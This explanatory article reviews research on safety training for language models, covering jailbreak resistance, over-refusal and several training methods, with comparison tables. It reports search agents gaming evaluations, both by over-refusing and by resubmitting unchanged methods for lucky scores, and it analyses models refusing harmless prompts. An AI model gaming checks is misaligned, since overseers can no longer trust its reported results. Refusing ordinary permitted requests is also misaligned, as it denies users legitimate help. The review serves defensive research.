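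Over-refusal was the agents' easiest way to look safer. In a separate experiment, each team of agents optimised for a single jailbreak test, and its methods had to meet a minimum level of benign compliance. On HarmBench, the methods that fell below this minimum closed 80.1% of the safety gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods that met it. One rejected model answered only 6% of harmless prompts.

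The winners of these single-test searches showed almost no average improvement on three other measures. One of the three was the share of harmless prompts answered, so the average combines safety with helpfulness. Chen and colleagues recommend optimising for several tests together.

The same pattern appeared in larger models when agents tried to correct ten safety failures at once. Of 73 rejected versions of GLM-4-32B, 69 refused too much, as did 84 of 90 rejected versions of Qwen2.5-72B. The highest-scoring rejected version of GLM scored 48.0 on safety, against 21.6 for the best accepted one. It closed 43.2% of the gap on helping with harm, and the accepted version closed 9.4%. The limit on over-refusal therefore ruled out a large part of the apparent safety gain, though a longer search might have found a better compromise.

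Automated search also creates an incentive to exploit random variation. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score. A developer can guard against lucky scores by retraining the winning recipe with several random seeds.

The agents' jailbreak methods typically used about 900 examples, and those with more data did not score noticeably better. Changing the data may achieve less than changing the training method. For the tendency to agree with users' false beliefs, agents limited to SFT closed at most 6.0% of the gap, however they built their data, while agents free to choose any training method closed 26.4%. Chen and colleagues treat this as a case study because it covers one failure in one 2-billion-parameter model.

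## When does changing the training method work better than changing the mixture?

A mixture determines which examples a model trains on and how often. A developer can also change the target responses, the loss function or the order of the training stages. These changes can help where adding examples works badly, such as against attackers who adapt, or on requests where neither a full answer nor a refusal is right. They also have drawbacks, including large losses in instruction following, maths and science in some experiments.

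### Answering a disguised request like the plain one

When a model refuses a plain harmful request, *consistency training* teaches it to give the same answer when the request is disguised. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested the method on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They disguised harmful requests from HarmBench in several ways and kept the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. This left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model.

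The simpler version of the method is SFT with an unusual target:

$$L=-\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{plain}}\mid x_{\text{disguised}})$$

Here *y*_plain is the answer the model gave to the plain request before training. WildJailbreak also reuses one refusal for both wordings, but another model wrote its refusals.

The other version uses the model's hidden states instead of answers. It compares the states for the two prompts over their shared ending, and trains the model to make the states for the disguised prompt resemble those for the plain one.

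The table shows results for two models. "Older model's answers" means SFT on refusals from the previous model generation. DPO uses the answer to the plain request as the preferred response and the answer to the disguised request as the rejected one.

| Model | Training | Jailbreaks that succeed (ClearHarm) | Jailbreaks that succeed (WildGuardTest) | Borderline benign refused (XSTest) | Jailbreak-shaped benign refused |
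|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 76.4% | 55.5% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| | Older model's answers | 6.1% | 17.4% | 16.7% | 30.1% |
| | DPO | 5.6% | 14.1% | 14.0% | 23.8% |
| | Consistent answers | 11.0% | 18.4% | 7.0% | 10.6% |
| | Consistent hidden states | 56.3% | 38.7% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 10.5% | 1.9% |
| | Older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 12.5% |
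| | DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 16.3% | 36.2% |
| | Consistent answers | 2.9% | 8.4% | 22.1% | 26.9% |
| | Consistent hidden states | 52.2% | 24.0% | 18.6% | 4.8% |

Training on consistent answers stopped most jailbreaks, but Gemini then refused over a quarter of the harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. This is probably because the researchers kept only requests that the model refused in plain form, so every target was a refusal. That made the mixture jailbreaks-only, which had caused the same over-refusal in the WildJailbreak experiments.

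The method doesn't require such one-sided data. For a harmless question inside a role-play, the target could be the model's answer to the same question without the role-play. Irpan and colleagues left out examples that discourage over-refusal so they could compare the methods in isolation, and they expect a suitable mixture to solve the problem.

Training on hidden states caused fewer refusals of jailbreak-shaped prompts but left both models vulnerable to about half of the ClearHarm attacks. Its effect on XSTest is less certain because the test had only 86 prompts, and Gemini's rise from 10.5% to 18.6% amounts to seven of them.

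The results also don't establish whether a model's own answers make better training targets. Training Gemma on its own answers led to far fewer false refusals than training it on the older model's answers, but slightly more successful attacks. For Gemini, using its own answers led to more false refusals and fewer successful attacks, which could simply mean that the model refused more readily.

### Training on the model's current answers

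In SFT, the target answers stay fixed while the model changes. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead had the model write a new answer to the disguised request at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, given the plain request, then scores each token of that answer. Training reduces the average of

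$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x_{\text{disguised}})-\log\pi_{\text{copy}}(y_t\mid y_{<t},x_{\text{plain}})$$

where *y*ₜ is the current token and *y*₍<ₜ₎ the tokens before it. Suppose the model starts its answer with "Sure", to which it gives a probability of 0.8, while the copy gives that word a probability of 0.01. The difference is ln 80, or about 4.4, so training pushes strongly against that opening. No one has to write a target answer.

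The training set had 100 harmful requests, each disguised with a role-play or an invented scenario. For the hardest test, the researchers trained a separate attacker against each finished model and gave it up to 40 attempts at each of 83 unseen requests. The table compares ordinary consistency training by SFT with the on-policy version. The IFEval score is the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint under the strict rule.

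| Model | Training | Adaptive ASR | IFEval | Maths (MATH-500) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 95% | 84.3% | 89.2% | 40.9% |
| | SFT | 16.9% | 45.3% | 87.6% | 39.4% |
| | On-policy | 0.0% | 68.4% | 88.6% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 100% | 84.1% | 80.8% | 57.1% |
| | SFT | 12.0% | 76.9% | 57.4% | 16.7% |
| | On-policy | 1.2% | 76.2% | 59.2% | 37.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 94% | 74.1% | 90.6% | 62.6% |
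| | SFT | 0.0% | 10.2% | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| | On-policy | 0.0% | 62.1% | 88.4% | 57.6% |

Both methods reduced the success rate of fixed jailbreaks to about 4% or less, so they differed clearly only against the adaptive attacker. The on-policy models resisted it almost completely. However, the attacker started from the same kinds of role-play and scenario that the models had trained on, so this result is weak evidence of how well they would resist other kinds of attack.

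On-policy training lowered the IFEval score by 8 to 16 points, well beyond the margin of error in all three models, and Qwen3-8B also lost about 20 points in both maths and science. The description "minimal capability degradation" understates these losses. The loss on IFEval may follow from the method's aim. Consistency training teaches a model to ignore the text around a request, which can include a word limit or a required format. Irpan and colleagues had warned that models might learn to ignore too much. Qwen3-4B fits this explanation, because its maths score hardly changed while its IFEval score fell sharply. It may also have refused some of the IFEval prompts, but the paper does not report whether it did.

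The SFT baseline is weak as well. Han and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for on-policy training on all three models. They also made five to nine passes over the SFT data, while Irpan and colleagues made only one over theirs. After SFT, gpt-oss-20b scored 3.5% on a four-choice science test where guessing would score 25%, so it had largely stopped giving usable answers. Han and colleagues write that this model over-refused much more than the on-policy one, but they give no over-refusal rate for either.

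On-policy training is also slower, since the model must generate new answers throughout training. On-policy training for all three models took about 16 hours, compared with about 20 minutes for SFT on partly different hardware.

### A few thousand preference pairs

DPO can use the same idea at low cost. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) built Egida, a dataset of 2,949 harmful requests expanded with jailbreaks to 61,830 prompts. For each target model, they selected the prompts that drew an unsafe answer and used that answer as the rejected one. The preferred answer was another model's safe reply to the same request without the jailbreak.

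DPO reduced attack success by 10 to 30 percentage points in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of two sizes, tested on subjects and attack styles absent from the training data. Most of the reduction came from the first 2,000 training pairs, except in the smaller Qwen model, which improved steadily as the data grew. The largest of the main training runs would cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one. DPO had failed three times in the Manacá project, but the Llama and Qwen models had already learned to refuse before DPO, so it only had to strengthen an existing response.

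The effect on over-refusal depended on the model. Refusals on OR-Bench stayed fairly stable in three of the four models, but Llama-3.1-70B refused over 20% of the harmless prompts after training on nearly 4,000 pairs. With 50,000 pairs, many of them from other datasets, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of the full OR-Bench set and 70% of the hard subset. Qwen-2.5-72B remained stable even with 100,000 pairs. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues attribute these differences to model family and size, though the large models also had a learning rate ten times that of the small ones.

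Scores on multiple-choice and similar tests barely changed in the main runs. Llama-3.1-70B scored much lower on a test of written answers, perhaps because it refused more or changed its style. Either change would lower the score, because the test measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. The study gives no separate result for constraint following.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing safe prompts into such data, because adding general preference pairs weakened safety in every combination they tried. But their experiment measured only attack success, not over-refusal, and used general data rather than borderline benign prompts, so it is poor evidence against a balanced mixture.

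### Separating harmful from harmless before teaching refusal

Consistency training and DPO both teach refusal directly. Contrastive refinement adds an earlier stage that teaches the model to tell harmful prompts from borderline benign ones. Lu and colleagues start from the observation that training on one prompt changes the response to others. If a model learns to refuse a harmful prompt *x*, its tendency to refuse another prompt *x*′ changes roughly in proportion to

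$$\lVert K(x',x)\rVert,\qquad K(x',x)=\nabla_\theta z(x')\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^{\top}$$

where *z* is the list of scores that the model gives to each possible first token. *K* is large when the same changes to the weights affect both prompts. In their measurements, it was high between harmful and borderline prompts and stayed high throughout ordinary safety training, so refusal spread from one group to the other.

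The extra stage uses 500 harmful prompts and XSTest's 250 harmless ones. It pushes the hidden states of the two groups apart at a middle layer and freezes all later layers. Ordinary SFT follows, with 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals. The paper's proof shows only that the extra stage lowers an upper limit on *K*, which doesn't guarantee that *K* itself falls. However, direct measurements on a small sample show that it did.

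The table compares this method with the same SFT alone and with SFT that also includes XSTest's harmless prompts. The "other tests" column is the average over CoCoNot, OR-Bench, OKTest and PHTest. Answer quality is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to the SFT-only model's.

| Model | Training | XSTest refused | Other tests refused | Harmful prompts handled safely | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
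| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SFT | 27% | 22.5% | 72% | 50.0% |
| | SFT with borderline prompts | 25% | 22.5% | 77% | 50.1% |
| | Contrastive stage, then SFT | 2% | 11.8% | 81% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 34% | 28.0% | 95% | 50.0% |
| | SFT with borderline prompts | 26% | 22.5% | 95% | 49.9% |
| | Contrastive stage, then SFT | 7% | 12.0% | 94% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | SFT | 21% | 18.3% | 93% | 50.0% |
| | SFT with borderline prompts | 16% | 18.3% | 91% | 49.7% |
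| | Contrastive stage, then SFT | 7% | 8.5% | 91% | 46.0% |

Over-refusal roughly halved on the outside tests, while safety changed little or improved. Simply raising the threshold for refusal would have made the models less safe, so the results suggest that the models became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Answer quality fell slightly in the two larger models, and MMLU scores fell by about one point. Lu and colleagues did not test constraint following, and their safety tests consist largely of undisguised requests, so the effect on jailbreak resistance is unknown.

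The mixture with borderline prompts was a weak baseline. XSTest could supply at most 250 harmless prompts, one for every four refusals, whereas Li and colleagues had found that roughly equal numbers worked well. The resulting models still refused 16% to 26% of XSTest, even though its prompts were in their training data. A larger share of borderline prompts might have closed much of the gap.

### Changing what counts as a good answer

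Another approach is to change what the model is trained to produce. In 2024, OpenAI introduced *deliberative alignment*, which teaches a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers, and used it for the reasoning models o1 and o3. The developer adds the relevant policy to a prompt and asks a model to consult it. After a judge removes unsafe answers, the developer uses SFT to train the model to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the original prompt, without the policy text. The developer then applies reinforcement learning.

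Under this method the model still had to choose between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how that choice can fail. Given two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material, o3 answered the neutrally worded one in full and refused the one that sounded more malicious. It based its decision on the user's apparent intent, although the information was equally dangerous in both cases.

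Their alternative, *safe completion*, judges the answer. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward is

$$r=h\times s$$

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is compliance with the policy, both between 0 and 1. Useful alternatives count as helpful even if the model declines the request itself. The scores below are invented.

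| Reply to a question with both safe and dangerous uses | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Safe general overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The overview scores higher than both the full instructions and the bare refusal, as intended. But the response in the last row scores highest, so the formula can reward a mild violation if it adds enough helpfulness. How closely the method follows the policy therefore depends on how heavily the scoring model penalizes borderline answers.

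OpenAI also rewrote the policy. The model should now judge whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so it can give a broad overview when asked about car thieves' methods. It should still refuse if the user states an intention to cause harm.

To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, with the same amount of safety training and otherwise identical data. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses and about as safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. It was also more helpful, and its failures were less severe. The helpfulness scores cover only answers the grader considered safe, so the two versions' averages come from somewhat different sets of answers.

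OpenAI adopted the method for GPT-5, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

### What an over-refusal test then measures

A safe completion often partly answers and partly refuses, but most over-refusal tests treat each reply as one or the other. GPT-5's reply to the fireworks question first apologizes and declines to give the details, then points to safety standards and offers other help. A phrase-matching judge would count it as a refusal, while a judge that looks for useful content might not.

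Suppose a refusal-trained model fully answers 90 of 100 harmless prompts and refuses 10. After safe-completion training, it fully answers 80, partly answers 18 and refuses 2. Its over-refusal rate falls from 10% to 2% if only outright refusals count, but doubles to 20% if partial answers count too. Neither figure shows whether the 18 partial answers were useful. A test of such models has to report partial answers separately, as XSTest does, and should also rate how useful they are.

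Safe completions can conflict with instruction following too. The fireworks request asked for a concise answer, but GPT-5 replied with two lists and five bullet points. Such replies might receive lower helpfulness scores, but the published comparison does not measure this effect separately.

### Defences that leave the weights unchanged

Some defences act only while the model is writing. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how widely a model spreads its attention over the preceding text, relative to its own behaviour on the prompt, and weakens or reverses one layer's contribution when the spread stays unusually wide. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the share of jailbreaks resisted from 38% to 97% and lowered over-refusal from 5.6% to 1.4%, while slowing the model by less than 6%. But resistance improved by less than 2 points on Qwen3-8B, and over-refusal rose from 8.7% to 11.7%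 on Gemma 3 4B. Dang and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work. Such methods can also harm answer quality. In tests by Lu and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B, one of them nearly matched contrastive refinement on over-refusal, but the judge preferred its answers only 35.7% of the time, compared with 45.8% for contrastive refinement.

### Which baselines did the researchers use?

A new method should beat a good mixture, not just an untreated model. The table shows how close each study came to that comparison.

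| Method | Compared with | Harmless prompts in the trained baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency training | Untreated model, DPO and an older model's answers | None |
| On-policy consistency training | Untreated model and consistency training by SFT | None |
| Contrastive refinement | SFT with and without borderline prompts, and two inference-time methods | 20,000 general, at most 250 borderline |
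| DPO on Egida | Untreated model, and DPO with general data for attack success only | General preference data |
| Safe completions | Refusal training with otherwise matching data | OpenAI's own mixture, unpublished |
| TERM | Untreated model and seven inference-time methods | No trained baseline |

The evidence for changing the training method is strongest for safe completions, particularly on requests with both safe and dangerous uses, because only that method was compared with a baseline resembling a developer's full training recipe. Contrastive refinement beat a mixture with too few borderline prompts. Consistency training and Egida reduced jailbreaks, but the studies don't show whether a four-part safety mixture with general and constraint-following data would have done as well while causing less over-refusal and less loss of instruction following.
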